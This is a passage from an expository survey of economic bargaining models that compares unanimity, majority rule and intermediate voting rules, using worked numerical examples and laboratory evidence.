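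Two allies can cause the same trouble. If they bind themselves to vote together, nobody can reach nine votes without them, and they can hold out as a single party would under unanimity. An alliance whose members are free to leave is weaker, since the proposer can offer one of them slightly less than the pair demands and do without the other. A party can also have a veto under any voting rule if it controls something the deal requires. For example, C can block the three towns' waterworks if they can be built only on its land and the others cannot take that land by vote. The all-but-one rule protects a group from a single party that others can replace, so a group that wants protection from holdouts should count how many parties might refuse together and how many are irreplaceable.

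Miettinen and Vanberg also assume that commitments last for only one round, because tracking every party's position from round to round quickly becomes unmanageable in a large group. This assumption probably exaggerates delay in large groups under unanimity. Parties renew broken commitments after every failed round, so at least eight of the nine responders' commitments must fail in the same round. If broken commitments stayed broken and the demands did not change, failures would accumulate. With ρ = 0.6, the chance that at most one of nine responders was still bound would be 67 per cent by the fourth round. The parties would choose different demands under those conditions, so the figure shows only how much the ten-party result depends on commitments being renewed each round.

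Longer commitments seem to matter less under an all-but-one rule. If only one party permanently commits to a high demand, proposers can still get enough votes from the others to pass a deal in the first round. Immediate agreement therefore seems likely to remain one possible outcome, but Miettinen and Vanberg's proof that it is the only stationary equilibrium outcome does not extend to longer commitments.

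### Bluffing about a fallback payoff

In the commitment model, everyone knows what everyone else would accept. Real negotiators often don't, so a party can hold out without committing itself, by pretending that it has little to gain from the deal. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) model this kind of bluff in *Legislative bargaining with private information*.

One party, A, makes all the proposals, and B and C vote on them. A needs both votes under unanimity and only one under majority rule. B and C each have a fallback payoff that is either low or high with equal probability, and only that party knows which. If A's first proposal fails, the talks break down with some probability. Otherwise A makes one last proposal, and if that fails too, everyone gets their fallback payoff.

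In an earlier version of the paper, Piazolo and Vanberg (2021) illustrate the model with a total of 100 to be divided among A, B and C. If the talks break down, A gets nothing, while B and C each get either 10 or 40. These fallback payoffs add up to 80 at most, so agreement is always worth more in total than a breakdown. Suppose that a failed first proposal ends the talks half the time.

Under unanimity, A offers B 40 and C 17.5. B accepts regardless of its fallback payoff, and C accepts only if its own is low. A offers C 17.5 because that is what C could expect from bluffing when its fallback payoff is low. If C votes no, A will take it for a party with a high payoff. Half the time the talks then end and C gets 10. Otherwise A offers C 40 and, to save money, offers B only 10. B accepts half the time, and if it refuses, C gets 10. C's expected payoff from refusing is therefore ½ × 10 + ½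 × (½ × 40 + ½ × 10) = 17.5.

A could avoid delay by offering the other two parties 40 each, but it would keep only 20. By gambling on a smaller offer, A gets 27.5 on average, even though its first proposal fails half the time. The talks end without a deal 37.5 per cent of the time, although A could always have offered enough to satisfy everyone.

A has another reason to offer B enough to make its vote certain. If B is sure to accept, C's yes vote ends the talks, so C loses nothing by revealing that its fallback payoff is low. If B might refuse, C could reveal this by voting yes and then face a low offer in the second round, so it would demand more in the first. In this example, the minimum offer C would accept would rise from 17.5 to 40 if B accepted only when its own fallback payoff was low.

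Under majority rule, a no vote no longer helps B, because A needs only one other vote. A offers 20 to B and nothing to C, and B accepts at once even if its fallback payoff is 40. If B refused, the talks would end half the time and B would get its 40. Otherwise A would offer 40 to C, and B would get nothing. B can therefore expect at most 20 from refusing. A loses nothing by turning to C, because either party is sure to accept 40. A reputation for toughness helps a party when A needs everyone's vote and harms it when A can turn to someone else. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern when everyone knows the fallback payoffs.

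Small offers are enough to win votes under majority rule, but this also has a drawback. The table shows what the parties expect before B and C learn their fallback payoffs.

| | Unanimity | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27.5 | 80 |
| B and C together | 61.25 | 20 |
| Lost through breakdown | 11.25 | 0 |

Unanimity wastes 11.25 of the 100. Majority rule saves this amount but also moves 41.25 from B and C to A. B and C would have had 50 between them on average if A had never made a proposal, so majority rule leaves them 30 worse off. The party that gets nothing is always expropriated, and so is the party that accepts 20 if its fallback payoff is 40. Majority rule is more efficient here partly because it makes parties afraid to refuse a bad deal.

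The figures depend on which equilibrium the parties play, because what A learns from a vote depends on how it expects B and C to vote. Piazolo and Vanberg generally pick the equilibrium that is best for A, arguing that A could announce its next offer in advance and would have no reason to break its word. That choice helps explain why B and C receive so little under majority rule.

The two rules differ more when there is more time to negotiate. Under unanimity, if C has a low fallback payoff and B is sure to accept, the offer needed to win C's vote rises from 10 to 25 as the chance of a second round rises from zero to one. Under majority rule, the offer needed to secure a party's vote, whatever its fallback payoff, falls from 40 to zero over the same range. When another offer is likely to follow, a party with a veto has more to gain from bluffing, while a party without one has more reason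 to fear that the next offer will go to somebody else.

Unanimity causes no delay in this model if the possible fallback payoffs are close together. If they were 30 and 40, A would offer 40 to both parties and keep 20, because a gamble that saves at most 10 is not worth the risk of a breakdown. Delay occurs when the gap between the payoffs exceeds a third of what A would keep after paying both parties the low amount. That threshold is 13.3 when the low payoff is 30 and 26.7 when it is 10. Bluffing therefore does the most harm when outsiders cannot tell whether a party has almost nothing to lose or a great deal to lose.

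In a narrow range of cases, majority rule causes more breakdowns than unanimity. This requires that the low fallback payoff be below about 7, that the high one fall within a narrow band, and that talks almost always end after one failed proposal. Under majority rule, A may then offer both parties the low amount, because that gamble fails only if both have high payoffs, which happens a quarter of the time. Under unanimity, a similar gamble would fail at least half the time, so A offers both the high amount and gets an immediate deal. Piazolo and Vanberg call these conditions very restrictive in the published version of their paper (2025). Delay under majority rule may be more common in other settings. They describe a 2010 model by Tsai and Yang, with three rounds and private information about patience, in which majority rule can lead to delay and to coalitions larger than necessary.

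### Parties that never give way

Some parties will insist on a fixed share however long the talks last. In two-party models, even a small chance that a party is obstinate in this way can cause delay, because ordinary parties have a reason to imitate it and wait for the other side to give in. Ma (2023), in *Efficiency and surplus distribution in majoritarian reputational bargaining*, studies three parties who divide a dollar under majority rule, any of whom may secretly be obstinate. In one equilibrium, the loss from delay vanishes as the parties become more patient. Piazolo and Vanberg attribute this to the threat of exclusion, which removes the reason to pretend to be obstinate.

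In Ma's model, obstinate parties stay obstinate permanently, so exclusion can discourage tough bargaining even when a hard position lasts more than one round. The evidence covers only three parties and one equilibrium, and there may be others. Larger groups are much harder to analyse because each party's best move depends on how obstinate it thinks each of the others is, and every proposal and vote may change those beliefs.

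## Why majority rule can waste value: harmful deals and hasty deals

In the models of commitment and bluffing, majority rule saves value because parties that fear exclusion settle quickly. A quick settlement is an advantage only if the deal is worth making and waiting would not be better. A majority can gain from a harmful or premature deal because the parties it leaves out bear part of the loss.

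### Deals that reduce the total

Suppose A, B and C each hold 10, and a proposal would leave A and B with 14 each and C with nothing. A and B vote for it because each gains 4. C loses 10, so the total falls from 30 to 28. Unanimity would block this deal and any other that reduces the total, since at least one party must end up with less than it had.

If A and B could take C's money, they would have 15 each and nothing would be wasted. Buchanan and Tullock conclude in *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, another chapter of their 1962 book, that direct transfers are the most efficient way for a majority to exploit a minority. Constitutions tend to forbid such transfers but let a majority spend tax money on projects that favour its own members. A and B can then tax everyone 10 and spend the 30 on two roads, one worth 14 to A and the other 14 to B. In this case the ban on transfers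 leaves C no better off and A and B each 1 worse off.

Equal taxes limit the waste. A and B together pay two-thirds of the cost, so they will reject any project worth less than that to them. In a large group, a bare majority pays only slightly more than half, so a project that returns little more than half its cost can pass. If ten parties needed nine votes, the winners would pay 90 per cent of the cost and would want at least that much back. This limit disappears when the majority can put the whole tax on the minority, because its members will then support any project that brings them some benefit.

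### Tullock's road repairs

The argument goes back to Tullock's *Problems of Majority Voting* (1959), parts of which reappear in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of the 1962 book. Tullock's example is a township of a hundred farmers, with four or five depending on each local road. The township repairs a road if a majority votes for it, and everyone shares the cost through a property tax. A simple vote on any one road would fail, even if the repair were well worth its cost, because about 95 farmers would pay and get nothing. The farmers therefore trade votes.

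Suppose there are 20 roads with five farmers on each. Repairing a road costs 1,000 dollars, or 10 dollars per farmer, and is worth 150 dollars to each of the five farmers on it, a total of only 750 dollars. To get their road repaired, the five make agreements with the farmers on ten other roads, which gives them 55 of the 100 votes. Each of these 55 farmers pays 110 dollars for eleven repairs and gets a benefit worth 150 dollars, for a gain of 40 dollars.

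But farmers on the other nine roads make agreements too. The agreements overlap until every road has a majority behind it, and the township repairs all 20. Each farmer then pays 200 dollars for a benefit of 150, so all 100 are worse off than with no repairs. The farmers on any one road would not gain by refusing to trade votes, since they would still pay up to 190 dollars for everyone else's repairs and get none themselves.

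The economist Anthony Downs published a reply to Tullock's article in 1961. According to a draft history, Grandjean's *Gordon Tullock on Majority Voting*, Downs blamed the separate votes on each road rather than majority rule. The example partly supports him, because nobody would vote for all 20 repairs as a single programme. But even with a single vote, the farmers on eleven roads could pass a programme repairing only their own roads. Those 55 farmers would gain 40 dollars each, the other 45 would lose 110 each, and the township would lose 2,750 dollars overall.

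Downs also suggested a law requiring the same standard of repair on every road, to match a tax that falls on everyone. Every farmer would then compare 200 dollars of tax with 150 dollars of benefit, and a majority would reject the wasteful repairs. Majority rule is much less wasteful when a deal has to treat all parties alike, but most bargaining is over what each party gets.

### Paying a winner to vote no

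Buchanan and Tullock reply to examples like these that the losers can pay the winners to drop a harmful deal. In the example with three parties who hold 10 each, C would lose 10 from the deal and B would gain only 4, so C could pay B 5 to vote no. A would then have 10, B 15 and C 5, which keeps the total at 30.

A can respond by offering B more of the harmful deal, for example 17 for B and 11 for itself. C can then raise its payment to B to 8.5, which gives B 18.5. A cannot match that without falling below 10. But C now has only 1.5 left, so A can propose 14 each for A and C and nothing for B.

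The bidding has no natural end, because however the three parties divide 30, two of them get a total of 20 or less and can do better by sharing 28. Buchanan and Tullock describe the same kind of cycle among the hundred farmers, where a minority of 49 needs only two defectors to become a majority.

The bidding could stop if B made an enforceable promise to vote no when it took C's money. If the vote follows at once, the harmful deal fails. But C has still paid to keep what it already had, and A and B have learned that threatening C is profitable. Buchanan and Tullock accept that the majority might push for larger payments until C has nothing left, so side payments can prevent waste without preventing expropriation.

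### Settling for 24 when 48 may come

A deal that harms nobody can also waste value if the parties would do better to wait. The value of a bankrupt firm may rise while its creditors negotiate. A coalition government may last longer if the political parties form it a few weeks later. Eraslan and Merlo, in *Majority Rule in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining* (2002), adapt the Baron-Ferejohn model to such cases. In each round, chance determines the sum to be divided, everyone sees it, and the proposer can make an offer or pass.

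Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, give a simple version, which they also tested in the laboratory. Three parties can split 24 now. If they do not, the talks end with probability 0.2 and everyone gets nothing. Otherwise the lottery picks a new proposer, and the sum is 24 or 48 with equal probability. The parties face the same choice in every later round. Let W be the value to the group of refusing 24 every time and waiting for 48:

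W = 0.8 × (½ × 48 + ½ × W)

This gives W = 32, so the group should wait. Each party's continuation value is a third of 32, or 10.67.

Suppose that majority rule applies, everyone expects to wait, and the lottery picks A while the sum is 24. A can buy B's vote for 10.67 and keep 13.33. Passing would be worth only 10.67 to A, so A settles. Once the parties expect proposers to settle, the next round is worth only 0.8 × 36 = 28.8 to the group, or 9.6 to each party, so B will accept less. In equilibrium A gives B 9.6, keeps 14.4 and gives C nothing. The group gets 24, when waiting would have given it 32 on average.

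Under unanimity, A has to pay both B and C for their votes. At 10.67 each, A would keep only 2.67, so A waits. It would wait even if the others expected proposers to settle, because paying for two votes at 9.6 each would leave it with 4.8, less than the 9.6 it could expect from another round. Waiting is therefore the only stationary equilibrium.

The proposer considers only the continuation values of the parties whose votes it needs, so under majority rule A ignores what C would gain from waiting, just as A and B ignored C's 10 in the harmful deal. B accepts because it may be the party left out when 48 arrives. Before the first lottery, each party expects 10.67 under unanimity and 8 under majority rule, so a risk-neutral party should prefer unanimity. With a fixed surplus, it had no reason to prefer either rule.

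If the large sum is 96, both rules lead to waiting, which is worth 64 to the group and 21.33 to each party. Under majority rule, A could pay one partner 21.33 out of 24 and keep 2.67, which is less than its share from waiting. Even if the parties expected proposers to settle, a vote would cost 16 and leave A with 8, so A would still wait. Under unanimity, two votes would cost 42.67, more than the 24 available.

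The formulas in Agranov and colleagues' paper show where the behaviour changes, with 24 as the small sum throughout.

| Large sum | Best for the group | Unanimity | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 36 | settle | settle | settle |
| 36 to 54 | wait | wait | settle |
| 54 to 66 | wait | wait | settle or wait |
| Above 66 | wait | wait | wait |

Majority rule can lead parties to settle too early when the gain from waiting is positive but moderate. This range of gains is narrower when the rule is closer to unanimity. If ten parties needed nine votes, they could settle too early only if the large sum were between 36 and about 43. If they needed six votes, the upper limit would be 76.

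Where majority rule has more than one equilibrium, the outcome depends on what the parties expect of each other. In Eraslan and Merlo's example, three parties have a discount factor of 0.99 and the sum is 1 or 2 with equal probability. If they expect to wait for 2, waiting is worth 0.65 to each party, so a proposer must offer that much for the one other vote it needs. Settling for 1 would leave the proposer only 0.35, so it waits. If they expect to settle for 1, waiting is worth only 0.495 to each, and the proposer settles because it can keep 0.505. In a third equilibrium, the proposer settles for 1 about 94 per cent of the time. The parties' combined continuation value is 1.96 if they wait and about 1.49 if they always settle, so they can lose almost a quarter of the value because each expects the others to settle early.

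### When unanimity is efficient

Eraslan and Merlo prove that in this class of models the parties' total payoff under unanimity is at least as high as in any stationary equilibrium under another rule. It is strictly higher if the sum to be divided can take any value between zero and some maximum. Under unanimity, a proposer must offer every party at least what waiting is worth to that party, so the parties settle only when the sum is at least as large as the total value of waiting. Delays still occur, but only when the group as a whole would choose to wait.

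The proof assumes that all parties see the current sum and know how likely each future sum is. They are indifferent to risk and equally patient, and they get nothing if they never agree. They can divide the money any way they like. The sum in one round does not affect the sum in the next, and nobody can commit to a demand or hide what they would accept. Agranov and colleagues show that when parties instead dislike risk, every equilibrium under majority rule has a counterpart under unanimity that is at least as good for the parties. Risk aversion makes a party more eager to settle under either rule, but under majority rule the party also fears being left out of the deal.

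Eraslan and Merlo attribute the waste to missing contracts, since it would disappear if parties could bind themselves to bargain only with certain partners from then on. In the 24-or-48 case, A and B could agree to share whatever comes and leave C out. Waiting would then be worth up to 16 to each of them, more than the 14.4 and 9.6 they get by settling. The contract would prevent the waste, but C would still get nothing.

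Even when unanimity raises the total, it can leave some parties worse off than majority rule would. Eraslan and Merlo cite a case from Baron and Ferejohn in which three parties divide a fixed surplus and have a 20, 35 and 45 per cent chance of proposing. Under unanimity, each party's expected share equals its chance of proposing. Under majority rule, each expects a third, because proposers prefer partners who will accept a smaller share. Moving from majority rule to unanimity therefore shifts expected surplus from the party least likely to propose to the other two.

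### Unanimity can be less equal

Buchanan and Tullock expected any rule short of unanimity to favour the winning coalition and so to divide gains less equally. Eraslan and Merlo (2017), in *Some Unpleasant Bargaining Arithmetic?*, show that unanimity can instead produce the less equal division when the parties differ in what they can offer. In their model, each party has a plan that only it can carry out, and some plans are worth more than others, so the sum to be divided depends on who proposes.

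In their example, plans proposed by parties 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0.25, 0.8 and 1, and δ is 0.95. The table gives each party's continuation value. The last column gives the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all shares are equal.

| Votes needed | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Total | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proposer decides alone) | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
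| 2 (majority) | 0 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| 3 (unanimity) | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

Under unanimity, party 3 will not accept less than 0.86, since it can wait for its own turn to propose. Party 2's plan is worth only 0.8, so party 2 can never make an offer that party 3 will accept. Parties 1 and 2 have nothing to gain by refusing party 3's plan, so party 3 takes everything. Under majority rule, party 2 needs only party 1's vote. Party 1 will vote yes without receiving a share, because it cannot get a plan of its own accepted.

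Unanimity raises the total by about 0.03 here but makes the outcome much less equal. If δ were 0.9, the total would be 0.77 under both rules, but party 2's continuation value would be 0.09 under unanimity and 0.34 under majority rule.

Eraslan and Merlo prove that if one party has the best plan and all parties are patient enough, unanimity leads to more unequal outcomes than any other rule. If the plans also differ enough in value, inequality rises with each additional vote required, at least in the most efficient equilibrium under each rule. With three parties, the plans differ enough if party 2's plan is worth more than twice party 1's and party 3's is worth more than party 2's.

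These comparisons concern what parties can expect before they know who will propose. In the example, whichever of parties 2 and 3 proposes first under majority rule keeps the whole sum. Party 2 has an equal chance of being that party, but the final division is just as lopsided as under unanimity.

The result also depends on a deal's value coming entirely from its proposer. It therefore fits disputes where the parties must choose one party's plan, while Evdokimov's opposite result fits disputes where they pool their contributions.

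### Whether waiting can pay

In the standard Baron-Ferejohn model and the models of commitment and bluffing, waiting never raises the surplus, so a deal cannot come too early. Eraslan and Merlo let the surplus rise but leave out commitment and bluffing, so the parties in their model wait only when waiting is worthwhile. This favours unanimity.

Real negotiations may combine a growing surplus with tough bargaining. In the 24-or-48 case, unanimity is still better for the group as long as holdouts destroy less than a quarter of the 32 that waiting is worth. In the commitment example with ρ = 0.6, three parties lose much less than a quarter of the surplus, while ten parties lose much more. These losses come from a model with a shrinking surplus and might be different if the surplus could grow. Still, they suggest that the case for a veto as protection against hasty deals is strongest in small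 groups with good reason to expect a better deal later.

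## Intermediate rules, and losers who can leave or fight

A veto protects a party from a deal it dislikes, and so does the ability to ignore the vote. In the models so far, a proposal that passes binds the parties who opposed it. Often no court or police force can make a sovereign state comply, so a state that loses a vote can compare the deal with what it would get by resisting.

### What a loser can secure by fighting

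Suppose three parties divide 100, and any of them can start a fight that leaves each with 25 and destroys the rest. A and B have the votes to pass a 50-50-0 split, but C would rather fight for 25 than accept nothing, so A and B would end up with 25 as well. Only a split that gives everyone at least this fallback payoff of 25 avoids a fight, so the surplus is 25 rather than 100.

The threat of a fight protects C from expropriation, but A and B can still exclude C from the surplus by passing 37.5-37.5-25, which leaves C no better off than a fight would. With a veto, C could demand part of the surplus. The decision rule therefore still matters, but less than it would without the threat. In the standard model with δ = 0.9 and no fighting, a party outside the proposer's majority gets nothing under majority rule, but would get 30 under unanimity. If each party can secure 25 and delay shrinks only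 the surplus, that party gets 25 under majority rule and would get 32.5 under unanimity.

This protection depends on each party's strength. If A and B could join forces and limit C to 10, C would have to accept 10. If whoever struck first could secure 35, no division of 100 would keep the peace, because each of the three would need at least 35, for a total of 105.

Resistance can also be expensive without violence. *Abiding by the Vote* (Schneider and Slantchev 2013) describes the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified crops. After the EU regulated these crops, its imports of genetically modified corn from the United States fell from 211 million dollars in 1997 to half a million in 2005. The United States brought a trade case and threatened to cut off aid to African countries that kept similar rules. The EU then paid for projects in Africa to offset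 the aid those countries might lose.

### Votes that members will obey

Parties that vote together repeatedly have another reason to accept defeat, since they may lose the benefits of later votes if they defy one. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003; journal version 2006) models this trade-off. In each period, the members vote on a joint action, such as a common tariff, that works only if everyone takes part. Some members gain from taking part and others lose, and members do not know which side of future issues they will be on. If anyone refuses to carry out a decision, cooperation ends for good.

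An invented example with five countries shows how the model works. Each action is worth 6 to a supporter and costs an opponent 8, after all benefits and costs, and each country is equally likely to be either. The best rule, if somebody could enforce it, is three votes out of five. Three supporters gain 18 while two opponents lose 16, but with only two supporters the group would lose 12. Under this rule each country gains 0.81 per vote on average. An outvoted country saves 8 by refusing to take part, so it obeys only if

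8 ≤ 0.81 × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the present value of all later votes. The condition holds when δ is at least 0.908. Below that, unanimity is the best rule the countries will obey, because under it no country ever has to act against its own interest. But each country then gains only 0.19 per vote, less than a quarter as much.

Requiring four votes would not help. An outvoted country would still save 8 by refusing, while future cooperation would be worth less to it, so δ would have to be at least 0.921. Maggi and Morelli prove that the best rule members will obey is always either the ideal majority rule or unanimity. Miettinen and Vanberg's case for requiring all but one vote therefore holds only if something can make the outvoted party comply.

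The discount factor δ here reflects how patient governments are, how likely they are to survive, and how often the group votes. If δ is 0.9 per year, one vote a year is too few to sustain majority rule in the example. With two votes a year, δ rises to about 0.95 per vote, which is enough.

In this model, majority rule is easier to sustain when members usually agree, because cooperation is then worth more to everyone. If the five countries almost always agreed, a δ of about 0.73 would be enough to sustain it.

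A group may also need different rules for different issues. At δ = 0.92, future cooperation is worth 9.3 to each country in the example. An outvoted country would accept a loss of 8 to preserve it, but not a loss of 12, so a rare issue that could impose a loss of 12 would need unanimity. Maggi and Morelli suggest that this may help explain why the EU kept unanimity for foreign policy and the admission of new members while deciding most other matters by majority. They also find that an organization that can choose its size may move from unanimity to majority rule but never back. New candidates can only add to the value of cooperation, since existing members can turn them away.

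The threat to end all cooperation is not very credible, because it would hurt the countries that carry it out. Maggi and Morelli propose expelling the offender instead, which would deter it equally well. Their assumption that all members are alike is a harder problem. A country with a better fallback payoff would lose less if cooperation broke down, so they expect that the best arrangement may sometimes give a veto to only the strongest members.

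### Compensation and guaranteed minimums

Compensation lowers the external costs of majority rule and gives the losers a reason to obey. Suppose the vote in the example is three to two, and each outvoted country receives 3 after taking part, so each supporter pays 2. Refusing then saves an outvoted country 5 instead of 8, so majority rule works when δ is at least 0.860.

Larger payments would tempt supporters to vote no to collect them, hoping that the action passes anyway. In the example, voting no becomes profitable for supporters once the payment exceeds 3.6. Maggi and Morelli prove that compensation lets majority rule work at somewhat lower values of δ, but not at very low ones, because the winners would then refuse to pay.

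A guaranteed minimum forbids any deal that leaves a party below its fallback payoff. This prevents expropriation without giving anyone a veto. In Miller and colleagues' example, three towns, A, B and C, share 12 million under majority rule. A and B leave C out of their deals, and C expects only 3 million, half of its outside offer of 6 million.

If every deal had to leave C with at least 6 million, A and B would owe C that sum whether or not it voted for the deal. Winning C's vote would then cost another 1.33 million, the same as any other vote, so all three would bargain as equals over the remaining 6 million. Before the lottery, C would expect 8 million and A and B 2 million each, as under unanimity. The party left out would get only its minimum, but nobody could block a deal by holding out.

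Guaranteed minimums are hard to set because somebody has to know each party's fallback payoff. C would gain by claiming that its outside offer was worth 8 million. In the model by Piazolo and Vanberg, the threat of exclusion discourages bluffing under majority rule, but a guarantee based on the parties' own claims would reward it again. Guaranteed minimums are therefore most useful when an outsider can check the figures. A court can estimate what a creditor would receive if a firm were liquidated, but it would struggle to value a secret offer from a rival.

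### The right to opt out

If a losing party may opt out, the others can go ahead without it, and nobody needs to measure its fallback payoff. This reduces external costs, and it also reduces decision costs as long as the deal works without the holdout. If the deal needs that party's land or money, the right to opt out is effectively a veto.

Maggi and Morelli analyse a version of their model in which an action can succeed with only some members, and those who stay out get none of the benefit. When δ is too low to make losers obey, the best rule is for those who voted yes to act on their own once there are enough of them. If somebody could enforce the result, the best rule might have two thresholds. Only the supporters would act if there were a moderate number of yes votes, and everyone would have to act if there were more.

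Opting out is more troublesome when the benefits reach everyone. Schneider and Slantchev study actions that require a certain amount of money and that opponents can spend their own money to block. In one of their examples, 20 parties consider an action that costs 11 in total. It is worth 3 to each supporter and harms each opponent by 3, so it produces a net gain for the group when at least 12 parties support it.

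If only the parties that vote yes have to pay, a supporter can vote no and hope the others pay for the action. The group can discourage this by raising the threshold, which makes the action less likely to pass without that supporter's vote. But a higher threshold also blocks some worthwhile actions. If everyone has to pay, the best threshold stays at 12, because a supporter who votes no still pays whenever the action passes. But opponents must then help fund something that harms them, so this arrangement can require more patience.

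Schneider and Slantchev propose that parties too impatient for either arrangement give the money to a neutral agent, which acts only if the vote reaches the threshold. This costs more to run but works at any discount factor. They also dispute that unanimity has a special role when cooperation is hard to enforce, since it plays that role in Maggi and Morelli's main model only because the action there requires everyone to take part.

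Staying out of an agreement does not always protect a party from what the others do. The United States was not bound by the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, but its exports still suffered when other countries adopted stricter rules.

Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, finds conditions under which agreements last even though members can easily leave. In his model, parties can join or end agreements at any time. A new agreement needs the consent of everyone it covers, but a single member may be able to end it. The signatories share the gains so that each is better off than without the agreement. Heitzig proves that an agreement covering everyone will last once the parties reach it, however patient they are.

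Reaching such an agreement is less certain, and many of Heitzig's results about it assume that the parties can make side payments of any size. Under that assumption, three parties always reach one, but larger groups might form and dissolve smaller agreements forever. Heitzig does not settle whether this can happen in equilibrium. The risk arises when parties are patient or can renegotiate quickly. He notes that automated negotiators would face it because they might complete a round in seconds.

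### Separating a veto from a no vote

Parties can also disagree because they have different information. Under unanimity, one member may vote no because the proposal would harm it whatever the facts are, while another votes no because its evidence suggests the proposal is bad for everyone, and either vote blocks the proposal. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, argue for majority rule with veto power, which lets members express the two objections separately. A proposal passes if it has a majority and nobody vetoes it. They find that this rule is better than the usual unanimity rules for some members and worse for none.

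Suppose a reform is equally likely to benefit or harm all five members of a committee, and each member has private evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time. If they vote by majority and follow their own evidence, the committee makes the right decision 84 per cent of the time. If they did the same under unanimity, they would block a good reform 83 per cent of the time.

Members can do a little better under unanimity by voting strategically. A member's vote decides the result only when the other four vote yes, which is a sign that the reform is good. In equilibrium, members with unfavourable evidence therefore vote yes 58 per cent of the time. But the committee still blocks 49 per cent of good reforms and passes 18 per cent of bad ones, so it is right only 67 per cent of the time.

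With a separate veto, members can vote on their evidence as they would under majority rule, and nobody in this example needs the veto. A member who would lose even from a good reform could still use it. The rule therefore protects members as unanimity does, but leads to fewer mistakes.

In a 2015 World Economic Forum column, Bouton and colleagues call a version of this rule "unanimity with constructive abstention" and report that laboratory tests strongly support it. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe add that its results depend on how experimenters describe the options to voters.

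Unanimity can do better than majority rule when an outsider with opposing interests writes the proposal. Bond and Eraslan (2010), in *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals*, study a proposer who makes a single offer to a large group and must treat all members alike. In an example from their 2007 draft, a firm is in debt and its future cash flow is equally likely to be $100 or $200. The owner offers the creditors a share of that cash flow. If they accept, the owner keeps the rest and gets a further $120 benefit from running the firm. If they refuse, they liquidate the firm for $100 and the owner takes an outside option, worth $60 in this case. Each creditor has some private evidence about the cash flow.

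Under majority rule, a large group of creditors votes as if it knew the true cash flow. If the owner offers half, the creditors accept only when the cash flow is 200. The owner then gets 140 on average, compared with 120 from offering everything and always winning the vote. The owner therefore offers half, and the creditors get 100 whether they accept or liquidate.

Under unanimity, a few pessimistic creditors can block a low offer even when it is worth accepting, so the owner offers three-quarters of the cash flow. The most pessimistic creditor sees a one-in-three chance that the cash flow is 200 and values this offer at exactly 100, so everyone can accept. The creditors now get 112.5 on average and the owner gets 157.5. The creditors mistakenly accept even when the cash flow is only 100 and their share is worth 75, but the better offer more than makes up for this.

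Unanimity can also lead to a worse offer for creditors. If the owner's outside option were worth less than 20, the owner would offer creditors the entire cash flow under majority rule, which is worth 150 on average. Under unanimity, creditors would still get 112.5. An earlier draft, *Bargaining collectively* (2005), has an example in which the firm is worth 150 or 200 and the owner gets nothing in a liquidation. Under majority rule, the owner offers two-thirds, which creditors always accept. Under unanimity, they would also accept somewhat less, so the owner offers less.

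The two arguments differ in whether the proposal depends on the voting rule. Bouton and colleagues compare votes on a given proposal, so mistakes under unanimity are only a loss. Bond and Eraslan let the proposer respond to the rule, and the risk of a mistaken refusal can lead the proposer to offer more. A separate veto might remove this advantage. The creditors in the example all want the same thing, so if none of them used the veto, the owner could go back to offering half.

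### Thresholds when proposals arrive at random

Sometimes no group member controls the proposals. A committee that hires staff or chooses a site can only accept the current candidate or wait for another. In *Bargaining over Randomly Generated Offers*, Compte and Jehiel (2004) found that in such cases a higher threshold leads to better agreements but makes the group wait longer for them. In *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, Compte and Jehiel (2010) ask which threshold is best for a large committee.

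Each proposal in their model has a common value for all members plus a personal value that differs from member to member. In their example, the common value is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 3, and each personal value anywhere between −1 and 1. Members get nothing if they never agree. The table gives the average payoff in a very large committee with patient members.

| Share of votes needed | Average payoff per member |
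|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 75% | 2.5 |
| 100% | 2 |

With a 25 per cent threshold, the committee accepts any proposal with a common value above 2. Members vote for mediocre proposals because they fear the next one to pass will suit them less, much as parties in Eraslan and Merlo's model settle too early.

Under unanimity, the committee has to satisfy its unhappiest member, whose personal value in a large committee is almost always close to −1. Only proposals with a common value close to 3 pass, and each member loses 1 on average by waiting for one. Greater patience does not remove this loss, because more patient members are also harder to please.

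The best threshold in this model equals the probability that a member's personal value is above average, which is one half in the example. If a typical proposal put 70 per cent of members slightly above the average and the rest far below it, the best threshold would be 70 per cent. If every proposal had the same total value, only speed would matter and a lower threshold would always be better.

Unanimity would again be the best rule if a proposer could divide the gains freely, as in Eraslan and Merlo's model, because the proposer could then give the unhappiest member a large enough share to agree. In Compte and Jehiel's model, the committee has to wait for a proposal that happens to suit that member. Their result also requires a committee that is large relative to its members' patience. In a committee of fixed size, sufficiently patient members do best under unanimity.

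In *Bargaining and Majority Rules* (2010), Compte and Jehiel find that when proposals differ in only one respect, such as price, at most two members determine the outcome, however many votes a proposal needs to pass, but that every member affects the outcome when proposals differ in many respects.

A single threshold offers little protection to a minority whose members usually want the same thing. Compte and Jehiel (2024) compare a single threshold with voting by classes, where a proposal fails if a majority of any class opposes it. A class of three could block a proposal that harmed it, but only if two of its members agreed, so no member could block a proposal alone to demand more.

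## Laboratory experiments on delay and rejection

Models differ on whether a veto causes delay. In the Baron-Ferejohn model the first proposal passes under every rule, but in the models of commitment and bluffing, unanimity can delay a deal that would pass at once under majority rule. Economists have tested this by having people divide real money under both rules and counting how many proposals fail.

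Miller and Vanberg recruited 48 students at the University of Oxford and had them divide £20 in groups of three. The game followed the Baron-Ferejohn model, and each failed round cost the group 10 per cent of the remaining money. Half of the students played under majority rule, where two votes were enough, and the other half under unanimity. They played 15 games with changing partners. A computer then picked one game at random, and each student received their winnings from it.

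In each round, all three group members wrote a proposal and voted on all three proposals before the computer chose which one counted. This gave Miller and Vanberg 684 first-round proposals and 1,386 votes by members other than the proposer. They left later rounds out of the analysis because few groups needed them.

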